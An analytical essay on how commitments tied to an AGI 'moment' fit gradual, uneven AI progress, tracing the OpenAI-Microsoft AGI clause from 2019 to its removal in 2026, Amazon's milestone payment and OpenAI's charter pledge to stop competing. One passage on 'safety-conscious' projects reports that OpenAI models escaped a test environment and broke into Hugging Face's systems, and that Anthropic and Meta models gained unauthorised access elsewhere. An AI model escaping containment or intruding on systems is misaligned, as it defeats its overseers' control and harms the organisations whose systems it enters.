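# Commitments tied to a single AGI moment when AI capability grows gradually and unevenly

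## What it means to tie a commitment to AGI

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, and became its preferred partner for selling its technology. Once OpenAI's board decided that the company had attained artificial general intelligence (AGI), the AGI system would fall outside Microsoft's licence.

AGI means, roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive or economically valuable work. Researchers took up the term around the turn of the century. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, traces it to frustration with colleagues who trained computers for single tasks such as chess. There is still no generally agreed definition, but companies have written AGI into contracts, charters and public pledges that set out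 one set of duties before it arrives and another after. Such commitments need an identifiable moment when the duties change, whereas AI has improved over many years, faster at some tasks than at others.

The standard definition comes from OpenAI's charter, a short statement of principles that the company published in April 2018, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The 2019 contract with Microsoft uses nearly the same words but refers to "a highly autonomous system" in the singular, as techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reported after the contract became public as a trial exhibit. A collection of specialised programs that together outperformed people at most jobs might therefore meet the charter's definition but not the contract's. It is also unclear whether "most" refers to tasks,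 jobs or wages, and whether "humans" means average workers or the best specialists.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a more basic objection in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*. They like the definition's attention to real effects, but argue that it describes the state of the world and so can't be a property of an AI system. For example, whether an AI outperforms a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people, so no laboratory test of the software can settle the question.

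### The four parts of a commitment

Any commitment tied to AGI has four parts. The trigger is the condition that, once met, changes what the commitment requires. The decider is the person or body entitled to decide whether the condition has been met. The consequence is what then changes. The last part, duration and revision, covers how long the terms last and how the parties can change them.

In the Microsoft case the trigger was achieving AGI, but a trigger can also come before AGI. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI before OpenAI does. Its example of a triggering condition is a forecast, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

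In late 2023, VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI* reported that the decision belonged to OpenAI's nonprofit board. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told the outlet that it was unusual for a board to rule on something so operationally specific. He saw no legal obstacle, but thought the arrangement could lead to a "big dispute". The board owed its duty to the nonprofit's mission, and a ruling that AGI had been attained would take the most valuable technology away from Microsoft, the company's biggest investor. Under new terms between the two companies, announced in October 2025, a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025).

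Accounts differ on what Microsoft would have lost. OpenAI, as quoted by VentureBeat, said the licence covered only "pre-AGI technology", so Microsoft would presumably have kept the older models and lost access to the new one. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, makes the stronger claim that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have become null and void. The difference is very large for a company that had built products on the older models.

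How long the commitments lasted and how the parties revised them mattered most. The October 2025 agreement extended Microsoft's rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. Six months later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison reads as the end of the AGI clause. The parties had negotiated the trigger away before OpenAI formally declared AGI.

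### Why one moment looked reasonable

Someone drafting the clause in 2018 or 2019 could expect AGI to be distant, recognisable and decisive. A single trigger is sensible on those assumptions, although the clause can easily seem odd now.

The clause was easy to accept because AGI seemed distant. OpenAI needed a great deal of money for computing power, and OpenAI (2019) explained that it would rather license some early technology than become a product company. Co-founder Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that the licences would pay for the work on AGI, and that OpenAI would refuse any licence that conflicted with its mission. If AGI is decades away, this bargain is comfortable for both sides, because the investor gets all the near-term technology and gives up only something remote. The bargain became less comfortable as the early technology grew into an enormous business. Sam Altman, OpenAI's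 chief executive, later said that the company had had no idea it would sell products or need so much capital. "If we knew those things, we would have picked a different structure," he told a conference, according to Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI considers changing AGI provision to allow further Microsoft investment*.

AGI also seemed different enough from existing AI that nobody would need an expert panel to recognize it. In the 2019 announcement, Brockman described the AI of the day as needing a lot of manual engineering for each well-defined task. He said an AGI would master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person, like a tool with the combined skills of Curie, Turing and Bach.

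OpenAI also expected AGI to have a large and sudden effect. Brockman called beneficial AGI the most important technological development in human history. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI later wrote that it used to picture AGI as "a discontinuous moment" when its systems would go from toy problems to changing the world. Narayanan and Kapoor trace the same intuition to the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a true milestone because the explosion left no doubt that the bomb worked and its use had immediate consequences. They think many people expect AGI to share both features.

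OpenAI's early documents do hint that AGI might not arrive at a single moment. In the charter, OpenAI expected AI to have broad effects on society before AGI. The 2019 announcement lists what Brockman called "step function" advances, one for each year since 2012, starting with vision, then simple video games, machine translation, complex board games, and so on up to writing text in 2019. These gains were sudden, but they came one field at a time. If progress continued this way, AI could become able to do "most economically valuable work" without any single year standing out.

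OpenAI came to a similar view. In a February 2023 post quoted by VentureBeat, it called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence". Altman said in a 2024 interview that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, Scientific American reported. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Brockman, by then the company's president, said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026). He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and pointed out that it was no longer a contractual trigger, in remarks quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Siegler, a technology writer, saw all this as marketing, and he may be right. Brockman was promoting a product, so his remarks are weak evidence that AGI has arrived.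 They are better evidence that its arrival isn't obvious, because he hedged despite having a strong incentive to announce a clear moment.

### Three designs

The Microsoft licence is a single-threshold design, meaning its terms switch once, at one point. A voting age works the same way. Where the age is 18, citizens gain a full vote on their 18th birthday, although their judgement doesn't improve overnight. So gradual development doesn't by itself rule out a single threshold. The voting age works because the law uses age as a proxy for judgement. Age is easy to measure, and a birth certificate settles almost every dispute about it. AGI has no comparable record to settle whether it has been reached.

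A multiple-threshold design has several narrower triggers, each with its own consequence. Driving licences, for example, require separate tests for motorcycles, cars and heavy lorries, and passing the car test doesn't entitle someone to drive a lorry. Several frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have adopted safety frameworks that set separate thresholds for different dangers.

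In a graduated design, obligations rise with a measured quantity, either continuously or in small steps, as in a bracketed income tax. Suppose the rate is 20 percent on income up to $50,000 and 40 percent on income above that. Someone who earns $50,001 pays 40 cents on the last dollar instead of 20, and the tax on the first $50,000 stays the same. The system still has thresholds, but just crossing one changes the tax owed very little, so people have little reason to fight over which side they fall on.

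Real agreements mix these designs. The October 2025 terms kept AGI as a trigger and added compute thresholds, which would apply if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop its own AGI before AGI was declared. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to make a model. Engineers can estimate it without judging how capable the model is, which makes it attractive as a proxy. The 2026 terms are closer to the graduated kind in one respect. OpenAI pays Microsoft a fixed percentage of revenue up to a total cap, so the payments grow with the business and nobody has to decide whether the technology is AGI.

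### Three questions that people often merge

Arguments about whether AGI will be a "moment" tend to conflate three questions: whether capability rises smoothly or in jumps, whether it rises evenly across tasks, and whether its effects on society arrive at the same time as the capability. OpenAI's old picture, in which systems go from toy problems to changing the world in one move, implies an answer to all three. But the answer to one doesn't settle the others, and each question affects a different part of a commitment.

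How smoothly AI improves affects how hard it is to define a commitment's trigger. A jump is a one-step gain, on a stated measure, that is much larger than the earlier trend predicted. If AI jumps from clearly below human level to clearly above it, a drafter can set the threshold anywhere in the gap and everyone will agree on when AI passed it, but the parties may get no warning and no time to revise their terms. If progress is smooth, the systems just below and just above the threshold are nearly alike, so the drafter has to pick a point and defend it.

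OpenAI argues that in a discontinuous world, developers can only rehearse for the single moment when AGI arrives and treat today's systems with more caution than their power warrants, as it did when it initially held back GPT-2. In a continuous world, it says, they learn how to make the next system safe from the one already in use. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, calls OpenAI's message about the expected pace confusing and asks what "continuous" is supposed to mean. The complaint seems fair, because in "How we think about safety and alignment" OpenAI also expects the transformative impact of AGI to begin within a few years, and expects the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's does from the 1500s. Continuous progress can be extremely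 fast, so a drafter who assumes it will be slow will leave too little time for revision.

Uneven capability matters mostly to the decider, who judges whether AGI has arrived. AI capability is uneven when one system exceeds experts at some tasks but fails at others that people find easy. Moravec's paradox, an observation of this pattern from 1988, is that tasks easy for people are often hard for machines, and vice versa. Deciders usually rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. But Mitchell warns that a machine with a human-like score on an exam may be unable to do what a person with that score could do.

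Two honest panels could therefore study the same results and reach opposite verdicts, depending on which tasks each thinks important. Something like this happened in 2025, when OpenAI released o3. Some prominent commentators called it a kind of AGI, while others saw marginal improvements at best. Narayanan and Kapoor guess that people were thinking of different lines of work, and that the gap between general ability and useful work varies enormously among them. The disputed period is the time during which reasonable assessors disagree about whether AI has met a trigger. Uneven capability can make this period long, and while it lasts the parties don't know which terms apply.

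The third question, timing, creates a problem for the consequence that a commitment attaches to AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread through the economy, because firms had to develop products, train workers and reorganise, and that AI will be similar. They allow one important exception, that some effects could be abrupt if AI systems came to improve their own successors without limit, and they want early warning systems for that possibility. They add that definitions of AGI don't capture such self-improvement, since AGI could exist long before it or long after.

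If a commitment's consequence is triggered by AGI but was drafted for a transformed world, it fits badly when the transformation comes late. In 2019 OpenAI hoped that AGI would give everyone the economic freedom to do what they found most fulfilling. In that world, losing a software licence would hardly matter. But if AGI arrives decades before such abundance, Microsoft loses its licence in an ordinary economy, where it still has to serve customers and answer to shareholders. Conversely, if large effects come before AGI, as OpenAI's charter anticipated, duties meant to cushion them begin too late.

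## AGI clauses in OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft and Amazon

The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI went through four main versions between 2019 and 2026. Over that time, Microsoft gained more say in deciding whether AGI had arrived and stood to lose less if it had.

| Version | Trigger | Decider | What changes at the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | AGI, meaning a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board | AGI falls outside Microsoft's licence |
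| 2023 | Adds "sufficient AGI", the ability to earn investors their maximum returns | OpenAI's board, using a method that Microsoft approves | Microsoft's exclusive rights end |
| October 2025 | AGI | OpenAI declares it and an independent panel verifies it | Exclusivity, revenue sharing and research rights end, but rights to models and products continue through 2032 |
| April 2026 | No AGI trigger announced | None | Payments run through 2030 under a cap, and the licence runs through 2032 |

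Most of what is publicly known about the 2023 terms comes from journalists who saw documents or spoke to people involved, and their accounts don't always agree. The companies announced the later versions in short blog posts.

### The 2019 licence

Microsoft and OpenAI signed two agreements in July 2019, one on developing and selling technology and one on the investment. Britain's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes them in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), its decision on whether Microsoft had taken control of OpenAI. At first, Microsoft alone was responsible for selling what the partnership produced. A 2021 revision, which accompanied a further investment, let OpenAI sell products too. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's intellectual property (IP) was exclusive but left out certain IP, including IP relating to AGI, to which OpenAI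 kept exclusive rights.

The 36-page contract from 2019 became public as an exhibit in Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused its leaders of deceiving him when he donated to what was then a charity. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The contract's definition of AGI, as quoted by techyes, is nearly the same as the charter's. It includes no test or standard of evidence, so whether AGI had been reached depended almost entirely on the judgment of OpenAI's nonprofit board.

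The clause was meant to stop a potentially very powerful technology from being used commercially, according to a Financial Times report summarised by The Decoder, an AI news site. It limited which technology investors could control. OpenAI also limited their returns, because it was then a "capped-profit" company in which investors could receive only a fixed multiple of what they had put in. The CMA notes that anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Matt Levine, a financial columnist whom Willison quotes, imagined in 2023 how the two limits would work together. In his scenario, the board builds a benign superintelligence and sends investors a cheque for their capped return, and the investors complain but have "no legal recourse".

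A licence that excludes AGI is harder to draft and apply if AI improves gradually than in Levine's story, where the handover looks clean because the AI is plainly unlike anything that came before. If OpenAI trained a model that Microsoft may use, then trained it further until the board called the result AGI, most of the new model's methods would come from the old one, and Microsoft would already have a licence to those. The parties would have to decide which knowledge relates to AGI and which merely helped to produce it.

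### "Sufficient AGI" and the profit test

Microsoft invested another $10 billion in January 2023, and the two companies replaced their agreements with new ones that would run until 2030. The new terms introduced "sufficient AGI". According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, which draws on reporting by The Information, Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board found that its AI could generate the maximum profits its investors were entitled to. Microsoft had to approve the board's method for making this finding.

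According to a report that Willison quotes, documents OpenAI gave to investors put those profits at about $100 billion for its earliest backers, including Microsoft. Microsoft's portion was $92 billion. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that planning documents from early 2023, later shown in court, listed that amount as Microsoft's target return on roughly $13 billion of investment, or about seven times the money invested.

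According to California Insider's report on a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, the target would rise with inflation and by a further 20 percent a year from 2025 until Microsoft had received it. Leaving inflation aside, one increase would raise the target from $92 billion to about $110 billion, and four would raise it to about $191 billion. The Decoder suggests that the test for sufficient AGI followed the same figure, noting that the amount had gone up since 2023. If so, the test became harder every year, and an AI that would have passed in 2024 might fail in 2028.

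Public accounts differ on whether OpenAI actually had to earn the money. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, published after the figure was first reported in December 2024, describes systems that need to generate the returns. AGI was a long way off on that reading, because OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. The later report describes a test of ability, which an AI could pass before earning anything. The investor documents also refer to the "ability to generate" the profits, so OpenAI probably only needed an AI capable of earning them.

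Accountants can settle a test based on money already earned, but only years after the technology has changed. A test based on the ability to earn money requires someone to forecast prices, running costs and competition. A forecaster who assumes that rivals will sell similar AI cheaply will predict much lower profits for the same system than one who assumes that OpenAI will have no competitors. Microsoft's right to approve the method was so valuable because it let Microsoft reject assumptions that would lead to a finding of AGI, although it didn't let Microsoft declare that AGI was absent.

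Profit is also a poor measure of general capability. A company could make $100 billion from an excellent but narrow product, and an AI that could do most human work might earn little if several competitors had one too. The profit test makes more sense as protection for an investor. Microsoft had put in billions of dollars without knowing when the board might end its exclusive rights. The clause began as a limit on commercial use, but by 2023 it also preserved those rights until the technology could at least pay Microsoft back.

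Reports also differ on whether the profit test replaced the original test or added to it. The Information's first account, in the passage Willison quotes, describes the profit test as the only way for AI to qualify as AGI. The Decoder's later summary describes it as an addition to the original clause, under which the board could still cut off Microsoft by finding that AI outperformed humans at most economically valuable work. If the original clause survived, the profit test gave Microsoft less protection than the first report implied, because the board could use the original test, which didn't need Microsoft's approval.

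Another term barred Microsoft from developing its own AGI until 2030, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by The Decoder. OpenAI had good reason to want this, because Microsoft had access to most of its technology and could otherwise have used it to build an AGI, making the exclusion in Microsoft's licence pointless. But the bar had the same vague boundary as the licence. Microsoft was free to build AI models, and did, but each improvement brought it closer to AGI, and it couldn't easily tell its engineers when to stop.

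### The board that would decide

OpenAI's board kept the power to declare AGI throughout, but its membership changed in November 2023. Before the change, it had six members, three in senior jobs at OpenAI and three independent. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive without warning Microsoft. He was back four days later, and a new board took over.

Microsoft had no formal power over who sat on OpenAI's board. The 2019 and 2021 agreements had given it the right to appoint a director, which it never used, and the CMA found no such right in the 2023 agreements. But Microsoft still had influence. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, testified in the Musk trial that he had suggested candidates for the new board and had "proposed mostly general business leaders", California Insider reported. He said he hadn't thought safety was the challenge. Bret Taylor, who chairs the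 OpenAI foundation, pointed out that the outgoing directors technically appointed their successors.

Microsoft, the investor with the most to lose from a declaration of AGI, had a voice in choosing the board members who could make one, though none of this shows that Nadella was thinking about the AGI clause. The CMA concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it. The contract left the decision to whoever sat on OpenAI's board when the question came up, and the board's membership changed ten months after the parties signed.

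### The 2025 dispute

By late 2024 OpenAI wanted to become a more conventional company, and its AGI clause was an obstacle. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering dropping the clause so that Microsoft would keep investing after AGI. But by June 2025 Microsoft was asking to remove the clause and OpenAI was refusing, according to a Reuters story in Arab News, *Microsoft and OpenAI dueling over artificial general intelligence, The Information reports*. Most likely, OpenAI had found that the clause gave it leverage in negotiations and didn't want to give it up without getting something in return.

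The two chief executives also disagreed in public about AGI. Altman suggested that it was within sight. Nadella dismissed such talk as hype and "benchmark-hacking", and said the real test would be the world economy growing by 10 percent a year, The Decoder reported. That is far above the average of around 3 percent in recent decades. Nadella's test also depends on firms and governments putting AI systems to use, which could take many years longer than developing the capabilities Altman was describing.

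Both men may have been sincere, but each one's view suited his company. If AGI was close, OpenAI could soon free itself from Microsoft, and if AGI required an economic transformation, Microsoft's rights were safe for the life of the contract. Altman was also inconsistent about the term. In August 2025 he called AGI "not a super useful term", as The Decoder noted in an article on how much money depended on it. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later preferred to talk about building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and said they would "define what that means" when they got there.

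An unpublished paper made AGI harder to define. OpenAI had already told staff in July 2024 that it tracked its progress on a five-level scale, running from chatbots through systems that reason and systems that act on their own to AI that could do the work of a whole organisation. Fortune (2024) reported that the company said it was close to the second level. The magazine observed that the levels seem to imply steady progress, but that OpenAI could still announce a sudden leap to AGI, after which "everything changes" in its favour.

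In June 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI researchers had drafted a paper called "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities", which the company had not released. According to WIRED's sources, one worry was that the paper could complicate a later declaration of AGI. OpenAI described the draft as an early attempt at classification rather than a scientific paper. If the scale were public, Microsoft's lawyers could ask why a system that OpenAI's own researchers had placed at a middle level now counted as AGI. A five-level scale also has no obvious AGI threshold, since someone drafting a contract could set it at the third level or the fifth.

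Microsoft ended up in the stronger position because OpenAI needed its approval to restructure, and needed to restructure to raise money and eventually sell shares to the public. OpenAI also wanted to pay Microsoft less than the 20 percent of revenue the contract required. Microsoft wanted the AGI clause removed and its access to OpenAI's technology extended beyond 2030. One compromise under discussion would have replaced AGI with "artificial superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond human ability. This would have kept a single threshold but made it harder to reach.

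The Decoder reported that Microsoft was threatening to let the talks stall, which would have blocked OpenAI's plans while leaving Microsoft's existing rights to revenue and profits in place. OpenAI, in turn, was rumoured to be considering legal action against Microsoft for anti-competitive behaviour. It could also have declared AGI, but that would have been a drastic step, because it would have had to defend a contested claim about its technology, very possibly in court, against its largest investor and main supplier of computing power. The threat of a declaration still gave OpenAI some leverage. Microsoft was willing to bargain for the removal of the AGI clause even though its own chief executive said AGI was nowhere near, which suggests that it was more worried about OpenAI declaring AGI than about AGI itself.

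### The October 2025 terms

Microsoft and OpenAI reached an agreement on 28 October 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft accepted OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and received a stake of about 27 percent. OpenAI also agreed to buy a further $250 billion of services from Microsoft's cloud business, Azure.

The new deal kept the AGI trigger but gave an expert panel, rather than OpenAI, the final say on whether AGI had been reached. This answered the most obvious complaint about the old arrangement, that the company with the most to gain from AGI also decided when it had arrived. It did little to clarify the term itself. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out that the companies hadn't said who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use, and that Altman and Nadella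 didn't share a definition or a timeline even in a joint interview about the deal. Under the announced terms, the panel could also act only after OpenAI declared AGI, and nothing required OpenAI to declare a system that met the definition.

The new terms also limited what Microsoft would lose when AGI was reached. Under the 2019 terms, it would have lost the rights to AGI itself, but now it kept its rights even to models developed after AGI, subject to safety guardrails. Verification that AGI had been reached would affect only some of its other rights.

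One of these was access to research, which OpenAI defined as the confidential methods used to develop its models and systems. Microsoft would keep this access until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The definition excluded model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it behaves), the code for running and adjusting models, and data centre technology. Microsoft kept its rights to those, and TBPN Digest (2025) observed that it could therefore still build competing systems with them. Roughly, once AGI was verified, Microsoft could have kept using OpenAI's models but would no longer have learned how OpenAI made the next one. This would have mattered to Microsoft, whose AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, had reportedly complained for weeks that OpenAI was already holding back information his teams needed to understand its reasoning techniques.

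The 2030 end date limited how much anyone could gain or lose by arguing over AGI. Microsoft would have lost two years of access to research if the panel had verified AGI at the start of 2029, but only a few weeks if it had done so in November 2030. An end date like this keeps the single threshold but makes it less important as the date approaches.

Revenue sharing had no such backstop, and much more money was at stake. According to Techyes (2026), the payments were to continue until AGI. If OpenAI earned $50 billion a year and paid Microsoft 20 percent of it, each year of delay in verifying AGI would cost OpenAI $10 billion. Microsoft's new stake would offset little of its loss once the payments ended, since a 27 percent owner would benefit from at most $2.7 billion of the $10 billion that OpenAI kept. AGI would also end Microsoft's exclusive licence and the requirement that OpenAI sell software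 developers access to its models only through Azure. OpenAI therefore still had a strong incentive to declare AGI early, but the panel would have to verify the declaration.

The agreement also let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other partners, which it had previously been barred from doing. Compute thresholds applied only if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology before a declaration of AGI, and OpenAI described them as much larger than the systems then used to train leading models. This was clearly better drafting than the bar, because Microsoft's engineers could tell when they were close to a compute limit but not when they were close to AGI. However, an efficient developer could reach the same capability with less compute. The thresholds also gave OpenAI a small reason to delay declaring AGI, because a declaration would lift the limit on Microsoft, the largest competitor among its investors.

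### From "unchanged" to "independent of technology progress"

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon. Amazon is Microsoft's main rival in cloud computing, so the news raised the question of whether Microsoft's rights still held. In a joint statement the same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said that nothing in the announcements changed the terms they had shared in October and that Microsoft kept its exclusive licence. They also said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved remained the same.

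Two months later, on 27 April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft amended nearly all of these terms. Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive but still ran through 2032. OpenAI could now sell all its products through any cloud provider, though they would normally appear first on Azure. Microsoft stopped sharing its own revenue with OpenAI. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue at the same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

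The February statement accurately described the contract at the time, but anyone who took it as a sign that the AGI process would last was proved wrong within 60 days. The parties to a private contract can change it whenever both agree, and jointly stating that the terms are unchanged doesn't commit either party to keeping them.

The April announcement doesn't mention AGI, the expert panel or research rights. Willison concluded that the clause no longer applied, but added "as far as I can tell". Techyes reached the same conclusion with less hesitation, reasoning that technology progress must include AGI. Greg Brockman later said that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger, which supports their conclusion. They are probably right, although the panel could still have a role under an unpublished term without contradicting anything the companies have announced.

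Both sides benefited immediately. OpenAI could now sell through Amazon and other cloud companies, and the cap limited its total payments to Microsoft. Microsoft no longer had to make its own payments to OpenAI or worry that a declaration of AGI would end its income early. It gave up exclusivity, the most valuable part of the original deal, but as a major shareholder it would still profit from OpenAI's sales elsewhere.

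Replacing the AGI trigger with a fixed date is harder to value because the effect depends on when the panel would have verified AGI. At the same illustrative rate of $10 billion a year, if the panel would have verified AGI at the end of 2028, the new terms cost OpenAI two extra years of payments, or $20 billion, unless the cap stops them sooner. If the panel would not have verified it until the end of 2035, the new terms save OpenAI five years of payments, or $50 billion.

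On this point, each company accepted a trade that looks bad given its own chief executive's public view of AGI. OpenAI agreed to keep paying after AGI arrived, even though Altman had suggested it was close. Microsoft gave up payments that might have gone on for decades, although Nadella had called AGI hype. Perhaps neither man was as confident as he sounded. Both companies may also have been willing to give up money for certainty, since a dispute over the word could have tied up billions of dollars and worried the investors OpenAI needed for a public offering. The April announcement cites "certainty" and "greater predictability" as reasons for the change.

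### Amazon's second payment

Amazon split its investment in OpenAI into two instalments, the second worth $35 billion. Amazon could be obliged to pay the second if OpenAI held a public offering of its shares or if it met a milestone that is redacted from the public version of the agreement. Press reports said that AGI was among the conditions, but outsiders can't confirm that or see how the parties defined the term.

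If the reports were right, AGI would have triggered a $35 billion payment from Amazon, whereas under Microsoft's contract it would have ended rights that Microsoft already had. OpenAI stood to gain from an early finding of AGI in both cases, because it would also have kept more of its technology and revenue when Microsoft's rights ended. An investor in either position would want a precise definition of AGI or a say in deciding whether it had been reached.

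Altman said that OpenAI was no longer making new deals that stop at AGI. This is compatible with the press reports, because a deal under which an investor pays more once AGI arrives doesn't stop at AGI. His remark suggests that OpenAI had come to see the Microsoft clause as a mistake, or at least as a term that new investors wouldn't accept.

The public offering was a much easier trigger to verify, because no panel has to decide whether a company's shares trade on an exchange. A listing is weak evidence of capability, but Amazon may not have cared. An investor mainly wants a stake that is worth having and that it can eventually sell, and a listing is good evidence of both.

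Amazon had paid the full $35 billion by the end of July 2026, and OpenAI had not listed its shares. The agreement also allowed Amazon to pay at its own discretion, and it could have paid early because it wanted the shares sooner or because OpenAI needed the money. The payment therefore doesn't show that OpenAI had reached the hidden milestone or, if that milestone was AGI, that Amazon had in effect accepted that AGI existed.

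## OpenAI's pledge to stop competing when another project nears AGI

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. OpenAI said it was worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for adequate safety precautions. The Microsoft and Amazon deals, by contrast, dealt with what would happen if OpenAI itself reached AGI.

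This stop-and-assist pledge follows from OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. OpenAI wrote that it would consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others to achieve this. With one fewer close rival, a leading project can spend longer on testing without losing its lead, and it would also gain OpenAI's researchers. But the charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI, on the grounds that policy and safety advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. OpenAI would give up that position if it stopped competing, so its leaders would want to be very sure that the other project was near AGI.

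### What the trigger requires

"Value-aligned" presumably means that the other project shares OpenAI's aim of benefiting everyone, though OpenAI didn't define the term. A dispute in early 2026 shows how hard this would be to judge. Anthropic, a rival developer founded by former OpenAI staff, refused to give the US government unrestricted access to its AI for military use. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that OpenAI then signed its own deal with the Department of War. An OpenAI executive could conclude from these events that Anthropic's values differ from OpenAI's, so the pledge doesn't cover it, while a critic could conclude that Anthropic is the kind of project OpenAI had in mind in 2018.

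"Safety-conscious" is a lower standard than "safe", because a project can take the dangers seriously and still make bad mistakes. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocates that monitors whether OpenAI keeps to its charitable mission, points out that models from Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Few leading developers would count as safety-conscious if such incidents disqualified them, but almost any company with a safety team would if they didn't.

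The phrase "comes close to building AGI before we do" is ambiguous too. It could mean that the other project gets close to AGI before OpenAI gets close. On that reading, the pledge doesn't apply once OpenAI is close itself. It could also mean that the other project is about to beat OpenAI to AGI, in which case the pledge applies even if OpenAI is only a few months behind. The first reading fits the grammar at least as well, but the second fits OpenAI's worry about a race much better, since a competitor that is far behind isn't really racing.

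The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years only as an example of a "typical triggering condition", and OpenAI said it would work out the specifics in "case-by-case agreements". So nothing happens automatically when the condition is met. OpenAI would have to negotiate with the other project, which might not want to give a competitor's staff access to its models. The two companies would also have to deal with competition law, which normally forbids rivals from agreeing not to compete.

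### A forecast needs a forecaster

Under the Microsoft contract, OpenAI's board had to decide whether AGI existed. The charter's example condition depends instead on a forecast, which can trigger the pledge up to two years before AGI arrives. A pledge that took effect only when AGI arrived would come too late to prevent a dangerous race.

The disadvantage is that a forecast depends on who makes it and when. Suppose a project has the same chance of building AGI each year. To have a better-than-even chance over two years, it needs more than about a 29 percent chance each year, because the chance of failing both years is then 0.71 × 0.71, or roughly 0.5. If a forecaster puts the annual chance at 25 percent, the two-year chance is 44 percent and the pledge doesn't apply. If another puts it at 35 percent, the two-year chance is 58 percent and OpenAI has to stop competing. Two well-informed people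 could easily disagree by that much, and the outcome wouldn't show who was right, since a forecast of 58 percent may have been reasonable even if AGI hasn't arrived two years later.

Forecasts can also fall. A project might have a 55 percent chance of success in March and a 45 percent chance in June, after a failed training run. OpenAI didn't say whether it would start competing again in that case. By then it might have handed over its best research and lost many of its staff, so the decision to stop could be permanent in practice.

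The charter doesn't specify who decides when OpenAI should stop competing. The natural candidate is the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which owes its duty to the mission and appoints the company's directors. But nine of its 11 members also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard published a year after the company restructured. The Foundation also owns shares in the company that were worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, and it will receive more if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) warns that this financial stake gives the nonprofit an incentive to favour speed when caution might serve the public better. If OpenAI stopped competing, the Foundation would probably lose much of its endowment, including money it plans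 to spend on curing diseases.

Independent forecasters would not have this conflict of interest, but they would have less information. The best evidence of how close a project is to AGI comes from unreleased models, which developers have little reason to show to outsiders.

### The argument that OpenAI should already have stopped

According to an argument made in March 2026, the pledge's condition had already been met and OpenAI should have stopped competing, because AGI was close by Sam Altman's own timelines and rivals' models were ahead of OpenAI's in public rankings.

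The timelines support this less clearly than they seem to. In a widely quoted remark that appears in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, Altman said that AGI would "probably get developed during this president's term". That term ends in January 2029, about 34 months after March 2026. If "probably" means just over 50 percent and the chance is the same every month, the chance within two years is only about 39 percent. For the two-year chance to exceed 50 percent, "probably" would have to mean at least 63 percent. By September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, Altman had become more definite, predicting that OpenAI would have AGI internally, by his own standard, before 2027.

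Altman's later forecast easily meets the two-year test, but it is about OpenAI, and the pledge depends on another project's chance of success. If the pledge doesn't bind OpenAI once OpenAI is itself close to AGI, his confidence is even a reason to think the pledge doesn't apply. The argument therefore also needs the premise that any rival ahead of OpenAI must be at least as close to AGI as OpenAI claims to be.

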